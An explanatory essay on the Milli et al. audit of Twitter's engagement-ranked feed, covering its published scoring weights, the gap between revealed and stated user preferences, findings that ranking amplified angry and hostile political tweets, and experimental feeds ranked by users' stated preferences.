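# The Milli et al. audit of Twitter's engagement ranking and what users said they wanted

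## Engagement ranking and two ways of reading what users want

In early 2023 Twitter, renamed X that July, ordered each user's feed by default using predictions of which posts the user would react to. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether this ranking gave people the tweets they would deliberately choose to see. They found that, compared with a feed of the newest tweets from accounts the user followed, the ranking favoured angry, partisan and hostile tweets, and users rated its political tweets lower.

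Platforms call any recorded reaction to a post "engagement", including likes, replies, shares ("retweets" on Twitter) and less visible behaviour such as watching a video or lingering on a post. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the predicted chance of such reactions. Twitter began to personalize its main feed with machine learning in 2016, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which drew on the company's own experiments. Before that, the feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Users could still switch to this reverse-chronological timeline in 2023, which made it a natural baseline for the audit.

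### How Twitter scored a tweet

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind its ranked "For You" feed. By Twitter's own account, the system began by gathering about 1,500 candidate tweets from a pool of hundreds of millions. The finished feed took on average half its tweets from accounts the user followed and half from accounts the user did not. In between, a neural network trained on past interactions estimated ten probabilities for every candidate: that this user would like it, reply to it, retweet it, and so on. A weighted sum turned the ten into one number:

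score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is its weight. Twitter placed higher-scoring tweets nearer the top, subject to some later filtering for variety.

Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt the ranker for a simulation in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts that can turn out right or wrong, while the weights are the company's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, describe how staff usually set weights by hand, using live tests, user surveys and their own sense of quality. Staff can choose these weights badly. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a thumbs-up, and internal evidence later linked the angry face's weight to more misinformation and toxicity.

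Several of Twitter's weights appear below, in the version that *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the code, sets out.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the tweet's author then engages with | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet" | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

The formula contained large negative signals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed them because they let users teach the system what they do not want. He also noted that the formula seemed to have no term for pausing on a tweet while scrolling, a signal he thought likely to reward trashy posts. The closest term was for lingering at least two minutes.

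Twitter published these weights a month after the audit's data collection ended. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, repeated an early reading in which one reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the figure in the table. By August 2026, X had cut the reply weight to 5. The published weights show what kind of ranker Twitter ran, but they cannot establish the exact settings behind the feeds of February 2023. The audit did not need those settings because it compared the resulting tweets.

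Such a sum can rank posts against a user's wishes. Suppose the ranker uses only two signals, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. A friend posts news of a new job, and the ranker predicts a 0.20 chance that the user will like it and a 0.01 chance that they will reply, so the post scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A stranger posts an insult to the user's political party, and the ranker predicts a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply, probably an angry one, so the post scores 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55. The ranker puts the insult first, although the user would say they want the friend's news.

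With Twitter's published weights for likes and replies, the gap widens to 0.70 for the insult against 0.235 for the other post. Negative feedback, weighted at −74, could reverse the order if the predicted chance of the user pressing "not interested" were about 0.6 percentage points higher for the insult. But this depends on people using the button, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe such explicit signals.

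AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people value when designers can only give them something measurable to maximise. A feed is a deployed example of this problem, with the engagement score standing in for what users value. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, funded the audit.

### What people do and what people say

Ranking by engagement relies on the assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want. A revealed preference is what a person is inferred to want from what they do, which on a feed means what they engage with. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Users in the audit were asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like the one on the screen. In the invented example, the user's revealed and stated preferences are for different tweets.

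There are good reasons to go by behaviour. Platforms can collect vast amounts of it without asking users anything. Writing a reply or scrolling for an evening also takes effort or time, whereas answering a survey question takes very little of either. Even critics grant that behaviour predicts well. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) cite a judgement, based on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always".

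Milli, Pierson and Garg call a behaviour "value-faithful" to the extent that users do it more to things they value than to things they value less. In their model, if nobody games the system, the best weight for a behaviour is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the predictions for it. A highly value-faithful behaviour that is rare, and that the ranker therefore predicts poorly, can need less weight than a less value-faithful one that the ranker predicts well.

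Twitter could also cite experiments. When it introduced the personalized feed, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the reverse-chronological timeline as a comparison group. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, analysed a randomized test of this kind at Twitter, where Milli was an intern and Hardt a paid consultant. Users assigned to the ranked timeline spent more minutes on it than users kept on the chronological timeline spent on theirs. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, likewise found that people with ranked timelines viewed more tweets in total. Twitter's engineers wrote on the blog of TensorFlow (2019), a machine-learning library, that company metrics and user surveys both showed people were happier with a ranked timeline.

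In the study of minutes spent, users who had switched the ranked timeline off spent more time on Twitter than those who had left it on, the reverse of the randomized result. They may have been a minority who were better served without ranking, or heavy users, who are also the most likely to find the settings menu. The data were not enough to tell which explanation was right. Either way, a rise in average minutes does not show how any particular user feels about that time.

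Ekstrand and Willemsen object on this point. They cite Netflix executive Neil Hunt's admission that the company's key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish a viewer who was getting value from one who was addicted. They argue that someone who says one thing and does another may misunderstand their own desires, in which case behaviour is the better guide. Or the person may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past behaviour entrench the habit. One of their examples of the second case is a social media feed full of "hate-reads".

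The social psychologist William Brady and his colleagues offer a reason why reactions on social media in particular might mislead. People are biased to learn from information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional ("PRIME"). In The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other*, Brady explains that these biases once served people well, because copying the successful saves effort and noticing who breaks the rules helps a community cooperate. A ranker that maximises engagement tends to promote whatever triggers the biases, and users who understand this can fake prestige or manufacture outrage. Brady calls this mismatch "functional misalignment", and expects it to make people think political camps are further apart than they are. The theory predicts the kind of amplification the audit looked for, but not whether people would reject such posts on reflection.

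Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, express the objection as a mathematical model. They imagine a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill or may hope the host will move the bowl, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases. Similarly, the platform in their model aims only to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

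In the model, two decision-makers share control of the user's behavior. "System 1" is impulsive. With probability p a post appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise "system 2", which is reflective, decides whether to continue. The model counts only system 2's satisfaction as the user's welfare. While system 2 is still interested, it gets an average value v from each post, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. Each post also takes time the user could spend on something else, which the model values at W.

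A session therefore has two stretches. In the first, which lasts 1/(1−q) posts on average, system 2 gains v−W per post. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps scrolling, for p/(1−p) posts on average, each at a loss of W. Adding the stretches together gives:

session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − Wp/(1−p)

A higher p lengthens the session and lowers welfare. For illustration, suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. When p is zero, the user reads 10 posts on average and has a welfare of 5. If p rises to 0.8, the user reads 14 posts on average, but welfare falls to 1. If p is zero and the posts instead stay interesting for longer, so that system 2 willingly stays for an average of 14, welfare is 7, but the platform sees the same average number of posts read as when p is 0.8.

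If p goes above five sixths in this example, a visit leaves the user worse off, and system 2, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. A platform that keeps raising p to lengthen sessions will therefore see its engagement numbers improve steadily until the user quits. The longest sessions occur when p is five sixths, where the user gains nothing from the visit.

The model's case against engagement is weaker than it may sound. Where more gripping posts are also better posts, the time users spend and their welfare rise together up to a point, then diverge. The model also assumes, without argument, that the reflective self's wishes are the ones that count. And it concerns how long people stay, while Twitter's ranker scored individual tweets. The point that carries over is that a platform may be unable to tell from behaviour alone whether more engagement is making users better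 or worse off, so it needs other evidence.

Surveys are the obvious other evidence of what users want, but they have problems too. Few people answer them. Ekstrand and Willemsen concede that users may not know what they want. Respondents may describe the reader they would like to be, and they get tired; the audit's survey took around half an hour and covered about twenty tweets. A feed built from judgements of single tweets may also be poor, since someone who wants one furious post about an election may not want ten. When engagement and survey answers disagree, it therefore takes a further argument to show that the survey answers are the better guide.

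### The problem of whom users follow

Earlier research could not establish that such a gap existed on Twitter. Observational studies had found that posts with more emotion, or more hostility towards the other political side, tended to draw more engagement. But users choose which accounts to follow, and some choose angry ones, so these posts might have done well with little help from the ranking. Research on YouTube had already run into this difficulty. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites, after many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

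Comparing the ranked feed with the reverse-chronological timeline removes part of the problem, because it shows how the ranker's picks differ from what the user's own choice of accounts would have delivered. Bouchaud and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter at about the same time as the audit and found more emotional content in the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues point out that even this does not show that the ranker exploits anyone's impulses. A user may want a columnist's furious posts but not her holiday photographs, and following her brings both. A ranker that picks out the furious posts would then be selecting what the user would have chosen by hand.

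The chronological timeline used as the baseline is itself partly shaped by years of ranking, because people are more likely to follow accounts that the feed shows them. The audit could not remove this influence. To tell whether the ranker served users' impulses or their considered preferences, the audit had to ask users to judge each tweet in both timelines.

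## How the audit worked and what Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues ran the audit without Twitter's cooperation. Between 11 and 27 February 2023 they recruited up to 150 people a day on CloudResearch Connect, a website that offers paid tasks. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used the Chrome browser, visited Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. The researchers split the period into four waves, and each person could take part once per wave.

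Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They excluded advertisements. An average of 2.35 tweets appeared in both sets, and participants judged these only once. That left roughly eighteen tweets per person, plus any tweets that these quoted or replied to.

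The survey mixed the two sets in random order. For every tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy its author seemed, from "not at all" to "extremely", and how strongly the tweet made them feel each emotion. They also answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right and reported whether it made them feel better or worse about people on each side. They also judged whether it expressed out-group animosity, meaning anger, frustration or hostility towards people on the opposite side from its author.

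The researchers paid participants $10 for completing the survey. People agreed to take part 2,504 times, which produced 1,730 usable responses. In 439 cases the extension failed or the person chose not to use it, and 296 completed surveys failed an attention check. The usable responses came from 806 people, of whom 359 took part once and 169 took part in all four waves. The researchers had aimed for 2,000 responses but ran out of money.

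### What the comparison can establish

The researchers compared the two timelines for each participant, rather than comparing separate groups of people. They randomized only the order of tweets in the survey, which kept factors such as tiredness from affecting one timeline more than the other. The audit can show how the tweets Twitter would have shown a person differed from the newest ones available, and how the person reacted on reading them. Because the researchers did not assign people to use one feed or the other, it cannot show the effects of using either feed for weeks.

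The ranked timeline reorders tweets and also adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The chronological timeline shows such tweets only when someone the user follows retweets them. Accounts that participants followed wrote 57 per cent of the ranked tweets and 69 per cent of the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues did not separate the effect of adding tweets from unfollowed accounts from the effect of scoring, so "amplification" in their results covers both.

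They estimated each effect as a difference in averages:

effect = average over users of (mean for the user's ranked tweets − mean for the user's chronological tweets)

The researchers averaged each repeat participant's results across waves so that every user counted equally. They then divided each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of users' averages in the chronological timeline to put different outcomes on a common scale.

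Tweets that a participant considered non-political counted as zero for political leaning, hostility and change in feeling. The political estimates therefore describe whole timelines, including non-political tweets. An increase could come from more political tweets or from more partisan ones. The number of political tweets barely differed between the timelines, so the increases came mostly from the kind of political tweet that Twitter selected.

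### More anger, more hostility and a little more happiness

The percentages below give the main results in plainer terms. The SD effects beside them come from the full answer scales, so they do not convert directly into these percentages.

| Outcome | Chronological | Ranked | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets expressing anger | 18% | 26% | +0.47 |
| Political tweets expressing anger | 52% | 62% | +0.75 |
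| Tweets that made the reader angry | 15% | 20% | +0.27 |
| Tweets that made the reader happy | 44% | 46% | +0.12 |
| Partisanship: political tweets rated far left or far right | 12% | 18% | +0.24 |
| Political tweets expressing out-group animosity | 37% | 44% | +0.24 |
| Political tweets that made the reader feel worse about the out-group | 34% | 38% | −0.17 |
| Political tweets that made the reader feel better about the in-group | 21% | 24% | +0.08 |

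The negative figure for the out-group means that feelings towards it worsened.

An effect of 0.47 SD is a small absolute change here, because users' averages over ten tweets vary little. On the five-point scale (0 to 4), average expressed anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55. A user would see between two and three angry tweets in the first ten, instead of just under two. Out-group animosity rose from 8.5 to 11.6 per cent of all tweets, or about one extra hostile tweet in every 30.

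Milli and colleagues preregistered 26 effects, meaning they publicly recorded in advance what they would test. Twenty were statistically significant. Testing so many outcomes makes false positives more likely, but after correcting for this, the researchers expected none among the twenty.

Two of Milli and colleagues' predictions failed, at least in part. They expected ranked tweets to express more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness than tweets in the chronological timeline. The first three rose, but happiness barely changed, appearing in about 52 per cent of chronological tweets and 53 per cent of ranked ones. They also expected ranking to make readers feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms keep the changes that bring users back, and pleasant feelings should do that. Readers felt more of all four emotions, though among political tweets alone only anger rose significantly.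 The rise in readers' happiness across all tweets is a reason to doubt that ranking simply made the feed unpleasant.

Ranking showed users at least as large a share of political tweets from the other side as the chronological timeline did. Among left-leaning users, right-leaning tweets rose from 8 to 16 per cent of the political tweets they saw. Among right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21 per cent in both timelines. Ranking also showed users more tweets from the other side that they considered extreme. Tweets rated far right rose from 2 to 6 per cent of left-leaning users' political tweets, and tweets rated far left rose from 4 to 8 per cent of right-leaning users'. Readers may exaggerate how extreme their opponents are, but the pattern fits the finding that users on both sides felt worse about the out-group after reading the ranked tweets.

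### How users rated the two timelines

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed, though people often summarise the audit as showing that users disliked it. Users wanted 65 per cent of ranked tweets and 63 per cent of chronological ones, and rejected 13 per cent of each. On average, they rated ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher.

Although users rated the ranked timeline higher overall, they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower on average than those in the chronological timeline. They still wanted 56 per cent of the ranked political tweets and rejected 22 per cent, compared with 60 and 16 per cent of the chronological ones. Users must therefore have rated non-political tweets higher in the ranked timeline.

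The small size of the overall gain is evidence of a gap between revealed and stated preferences. Twitter's ranker used a detailed record of each user's behaviour and kept people on the platform for longer than the baseline, which showed the most recent tweets first. If engagement closely followed what people say they want, the ranker should have produced a larger gain.

The lower political ratings support the same conclusion, but their cause is less clear. Users may have objected to the extra hostility, but they may also have objected to their opponents' views. Left-leaning users, who made up most of the sample, saw those views twice as often in the ranked timeline.

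### Checks and weak points

Readers can misjudge how angry an author is, especially one they disagree with, so Milli and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 label the tweets. It returned usable labels for 24,998 of 28,301 tweets. These labels gave similar effects for expressed anger (0.55 SD), partisanship (0.19 SD) and out-group animosity (0.25 SD), but differed in showing slightly less happiness in ranked tweets than in chronological ones. GPT-4 processed only the text, not pictures or videos, and could not assess how users felt or which tweets they wanted.

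The effects were also similar when the researchers counted only the first five tweets instead of ten. In their concurrent audit, Bouchaud and colleagues found that users viewed 30 tweets per session on average, so ten tweets would cover the first third of a typical visit. But people skim and skip tweets in ordinary use, and a few memorable ones may affect them more than the average tweet.

The sample was not typical of Twitter's users. In the audit, 53 per cent of participants were under 35, compared with 33 per cent of regular Twitter users in the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, and 77 per cent leaned left. A politically balanced sample might have produced a smaller average effect, because the share of political tweets expressing out-group animosity rose by 9 percentage points among left-leaning users, from 34 to 43 per cent, but by only 3 among right-leaning users, from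 45 to 48 per cent. The estimates for right-leaning users are also less certain because there were only 188 of them.

Survey fatigue is a smaller worry. Because the order was random, careless answers from tired participants would mostly add noise.

The audit also covers only two and a half weeks, and the feelings people report straight after reading a tweet may fade. Ranking had already shaped the baseline by influencing whom people follow, and authors may also have learned from it what gets attention. The comparison leaves out both influences, so it may understate how much ranking changed what people saw.

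### Elon Musk and the accounts that gained

Tweets by Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in October 2022, appeared 1,387 times in participants' ranked timelines and 151 times in their chronological ones. The next most frequent account in the ranked timelines, the US president's, appeared 295 times. During data collection, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets. Musk denied it, but Milli and colleagues thought their data suggested abnormally high amplification of his tweets.

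Musk's tweets made up about 8 per cent of the ranked timelines, and any special boost for him as Twitter's owner would be separate from engagement-based ranking. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports results without his tweets. If half of them expressed anger, the share of angry tweets from everyone else would still have risen, by rough calculation, from about 18 to 24 per cent. If all of them did, which is implausible, it would have risen only to about 20 per cent. Musk alone therefore probably does not explain the result for anger, but he could have affected its size. The data are public, so other researchers could settle the question.

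News organisations lost the most visibility under Twitter's ranking. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological timelines and 14 times in the ranked ones, and *The New York Times* fell from 529 to 135. The chronological timeline is not neutral either, because putting the newest tweet first favours outlets like these that post constantly. Part of the measured rise in anger may have occurred because the ranking removed plainly worded headlines.

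In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data to find out which accounts gained reach from the ranking. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones of similar background, and classified accounts by which side followed them. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked timelines than in the chronological ones, while left-leaning accounts reached fewer. In Democrats' ranked timelines, right-leaning accounts appeared about twice as often as expected from whom those participants followed.

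Efstratiou and colleagues ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to see what predicted changes in the number of participants each account reached. The strongest predictor of a gain was a reply or retweet from Musk since he bought Twitter, which was associated with reaching 1.5 more of the 376 participants on average. Accounts that posted more "agitating" tweets, which a language model had labelled as stirring up conflict, also gained. Accounts that posted more political tweets lost reach once the analysis controlled for agitation, as did officially verified businesses and government bodies. With all these factors held constant, leaning right no longer predicted a gain, but leaning left still predicted a loss.

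Efstratiou and colleagues present these as descriptive patterns, since Musk may have replied to accounts that were already spreading. Holding his attention constant could also hide a political tilt, because he had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice the 48 expected if he had ignored leaning. The result for agitating accounts supports the audit's main finding with a different measure, but the result for Musk is a reason to be cautious about applying the audit's numbers to other platforms, or to Twitter before he owned it.

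### How the claims changed before publication

Milli and colleagues posted the paper in May 2023, and the journal *PNAS Nexus* published it on 5 March 2025. In an early draft, revised after Twitter became X, they called the study a "randomized experiment" and said it provided "causal evidence" of amplification. They also called it a "randomized controlled experiment" in an article for the recruitment platform. In the journal version, they call it an "algorithmic audit" and drop the word "causal" from the claim about amplification. The new label suits the design, which randomized only the order of survey questions.

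Milli and colleagues also made their claim about polarization more careful. In the early draft, they suggested that the ranking algorithm "is more polarizing than a chronological one". In the journal, they wrote that the ranked timeline "may be more polarizing", and that the algorithm selects more polarizing content than one would expect from the accounts users chose to follow. The later wording is about the tweets Twitter selected, which the audit measured well, and leaves open whether those tweets changed anyone's lasting attitudes.

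The wording on users' preferences changed less. Both abstracts correctly limit the negative finding to political tweets. But a heading in the journal version omits that limit. It reads that the algorithm "does not cater to users' stated preferences", though the text beneath it adds that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. The one-line summary of the paper on the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile of co-author Yike Wang is broader still, with engagement-based algorithms in general said to "fail to meet user preferences".

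## A feed ranked by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues used each participant's answers to build a feed they called the stated preference (SP) timeline. Each participant had seen and judged roughly eighteen distinct tweets. The researchers scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to be shown tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. For a reply or a quote tweet, they averaged the scores of the two tweets involved. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

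The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and they describe it as exploratory. Nobody used an SP timeline, so the test cannot show how long people would stay on such a feed or whether they would enjoy it. Users rated the SP tweets 1.1 SD higher than the chronological ones, but picking the ten best-rated tweets out of eighteen is bound to raise the average rating, so the other outcomes are more informative. The table gives each timeline's difference from the chronological baseline, in SD.

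| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | SP timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Readers' feelings towards the out-group | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Readers' feelings towards the in-group | +0.08 | +0.09 |

Tweets in the stated-preference timeline were much calmer than those in Twitter's ranking and made readers happier. But they were slightly angrier and more hostile than those in the chronological timeline.

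The pool of tweets explains some of this. Twitter's ranker had picked about half of it for engagement, so ten tweets drawn at random from the pool would have scored roughly midway between the two original timelines, at about 0.24 SD for expressed anger and 0.12 SD for animosity. Choosing tweets by stated preference lowered these to 0.11 and 0.05, removing more than half of the excess. It did not improve readers' feelings towards the other side, which would have scored about −0.09 SD with a random draw and scored −0.10 with the SP timeline.

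### Which attacks users rejected

Out-group animosity depends on the author's side, not the reader's, so a hostile tweet can attack either the reader's opponents or the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's out-group made up 34 per cent of political tweets in Twitter's ranking and 33 per cent in the SP timeline. Almost all of the fall in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Partisanship fell for a similar reason. The SP timeline had a smaller share of political tweets from the other side than either original timeline, and a larger share from the reader's own.

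When asked directly, users rejected hostility aimed at them but kept most of the hostility aimed at their opponents. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more content that reinforces what they already believe. The finding also complicates the idea that engagement ranking shows people hostility against their better judgement.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, had reached a more hopeful result on Facebook. They argue that people favour their own group most when they act quickly, so an algorithm trained on quick reactions learns a stronger bias than its users hold on reflection. In their model, the chance that a user engages with a post is:

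P(engage) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Here u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if its author is outside the user's group and 0 otherwise, and b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people act fast. For a post with u = 1, the chance of engagement is 73 per cent if someone in the user's own group wrote it. If an outsider wrote it, the chance is 71 per cent for a deliberate user with b = 0.1 and 62 per cent for a hurried one with b = 0.5. A ranker that uses only engagement will put the outsider's post lower, although the user values both posts equally.

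The researchers first tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants chose films that strangers had recommended. They varied the strangers' names to signal which group each stranger belonged to. Participants favoured their own group more when rushed, and a recommender trained on rushed choices was more biased than one trained on unhurried choices.

They then audited two of Facebook's algorithms. In the United States, News Feed, which learns largely from fast scrolling, ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher than posts by other friends, even when users said they wanted both equally. Posts by same-race friends in the bottom quarter of users' preferences ranked nearly as high as posts by other friends in the next quarter up. In India, News Feed showed a similar bias between Hindus and Muslims. People You May Know, which learns from the slower decision of whom to befriend,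 showed no detectable bias in either country.

Ranking by stated preference would reduce favouritism towards users' own group on Facebook, but increased it on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, so that, unlike racial or religious bias, it persists when people reflect.

Two other explanations are possible. People may hide racial prejudice from a researcher but see no reason to hide contempt for a political party. Agan and colleagues doubt that their participants, who did not know the study was about discrimination, were hiding anything, but the social pressure on the two kinds of answer still differs. The posts also differed, since the Facebook audit compared posts by friends, whereas an opponent's tweet may come from a stranger and may be an insult. A user can reject the insult without rejecting the other side. Milli and colleagues similarly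 suggest that users might welcome civil tweets from their opponents, but that a pool half filled by an engagement ranker may have contained few of them.

### Breaking ties against hostility

In a second version, the SP-OA timeline, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the score of any tweet that expressed out-group animosity, whichever side it attacked. A hostile tweet that the user wanted now scored 0.5. It still beat a calm tweet to which the user was indifferent, at 0, but lost to a calm tweet that the user also wanted, at 1. The penalty therefore worked almost entirely as a tie-break. (The exceptions are some replies and quote tweets, whose averaged scores can fall on a half.)

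Attacks on the reader's out-group fell to 17 per cent of political tweets, half their share in the SP timeline, and users' average rating did not drop. Compared with the chronological baseline, out-group animosity was 0.25 SD lower, partisanship 0.17 SD lower and expressed anger 0.06 SD lower, while readers' happiness was 0.49 SD higher. Readers also felt very slightly better about their out-group than after the chronological tweets (0.05 SD). Neither Twitter's ranking nor the SP timeline produced this improvement.

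Some of these results also followed from how the feed was built. A tie-break cannot lower ratings much, and a rule against hostile tweets will reduce hostility. The researchers could not know beforehand how much hostility breaking ties alone would remove, because that depended on how many tweets users wanted equally.

Participants answered "yes" to about 64 per cent of tweets on average, or around eleven of the eighteen, so a typical user probably had slightly more wanted tweets than the ten places to fill. The pool also contained fewer than two hostile tweets per user on average, so swapping in one or two spare tweets could make a large difference. This is only an estimate, and users varied. The SP timeline's average score was 0.89 rather than 1 because some people wanted fewer than ten tweets and had to be given others.

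A platform would have far more tweets to choose from. If a user wanted only a tenth of the 1,500 candidates that Twitter gathered for each feed, there would still be 150 tweets for the first ten places. But the platform would have to predict users' answers, and its predictions would be fractions such as 0.81 and 0.79, with few exact ties. The tie-breaking rule would then become a penalty on hostility, and someone would have to decide how much predicted satisfaction to give up for a given reduction in hostility.

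Even if the rule only breaks ties, users did not choose it. Its defenders can reply that tweets a user wants equally still have to be put in some order. Breaking ties at random would preserve whatever hostility the pool contains, and breaking them by predicted engagement would probably bring back some of what the survey answers had removed. Hostile posts also affect people other than the reader, including the people they target, and a reader's own rating does not measure that effect. The rule also has some public support. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which US adults said that social media platforms amplify divisive content but should not.

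Jia and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking by "societal objective functions", which score posts for their effect on society as well as their appeal to the reader. Milli and colleagues compare their tie-break to this approach and give the example of an objective that favours posts expressing pro-democratic attitudes.

One objection is that users may not have wanted tied tweets equally. With only three answers to choose from, a user who badly wanted to read a furious thread about a local scandal gave it the same score as a mildly amusing video. The rule may have made the feed worse for that user in a way that could not be seen in the ratings. The category of out-group animosity is also broad, covering justified anger at an official as well as abuse.

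Platforms also have a poor record of telling such cases apart. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on minority users whose posts were treated as hate speech when they repeated racist language to call it out. A company that can quietly reduce the reach of hostile posts can also do this to other kinds of posts.

These objections apply more strongly to a hidden penalty than to a tie-break that users can see and switch off. The test supports only the tie-break, since the researchers did not measure what happens when reducing hostility means withholding tweets that users clearly prefer.

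### Ranking without a survey for every tweet

The SP timeline used each participant's actual answers. A platform has to rank posts that the user has not seen, and few users answer surveys, so it needs a way to infer preferences for other posts and other users from a small number of answers.

Platforms already rank feeds partly by what users say they want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, including Milli, reports on a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms. The signals it covers include survey questions about single posts, such as "How interested are you in this post?", and controls such as a "Show less" button.

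According to Milli and colleagues' summary of the workshop, the experts agreed that many platforms train models to predict survey answers and include the predictions in their ranking. They also agreed that survey answers usually correlate with the measures platforms use to track harmful content, and that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention.

Platforms that sell advertising have an obvious reason to resist any change that reduces the time people spend on them, but better retention could make up for shorter visits. The claim that surveys can improve retention is a consensus among people with experience of the industry, and it does not specify how often they do or by how much. Milli and colleagues add that platforms still give survey answers a minor role, partly because they are rare and therefore hard to predict.

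Another approach is to keep using engagement but to count each behaviour only as far as it indicates that the user valued the post. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a method for this at Twitter and applied it to data from millions of users. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation, and estimate:

P(user values the tweet | everything the user did with it)

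To infer from visible behaviour whether a user values a tweet, they needed one "anchor", an action whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button, assuming that a user who presses it almost certainly does not value the tweet. Pressing it is a stated preference of a sort, though it comes from a button rather than a survey.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the anchor works. Suppose users value half of all tweets, press the button on 1 per cent of tweets, and never press it on a tweet they value. They must then press it on 2 per cent of the tweets they don't value. Suppose they also press it on 1.2 per cent of the tweets they clicked on. That is 60 per cent of the rate for unvalued tweets, so about 60 per cent of the clicked tweets were unvalued. If the rate for retweeted tweets is 0.1 per cent, only about 5 per cent of those were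 unvalued. The platform can therefore infer, without surveying users, that a retweet is much better evidence of value than a click.

The full model also handles combinations of behaviours and the links between them, such as having to click on a tweet before replying. When the model was applied to Twitter's data, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. The weights that Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply 13.5 times the weight of a retweet. These weights are not directly comparable with the model's results, because a weight can also make up for an action being rare or reflect what the company wants to encourage. Still, the difference in order suggests that Twitter's ranker was rewarding something other than value as this model defines it.

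The method depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that the button carries the same information about value whatever else the user did with the tweet before pressing it. The method also requires an estimate of how users behave towards tweets they value and tweets they don't. To estimate this, the researchers compared recommendations sent at random with recommendations chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued more of the algorithm's choices. They call this step heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may raise clicks without raising value. Because they doubted that engagement measured value, they could not use engagement figures to check the result and assessed it qualitatively instead.

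Better prediction would not remove the political asymmetry either. If users press "See less often" mainly on attacks on their own side, a model anchored to that button will learn to hide those attacks and keep showing attacks on the other side.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask users about their values in general instead of about individual posts. They use a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is the dot product of the two lists:

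score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

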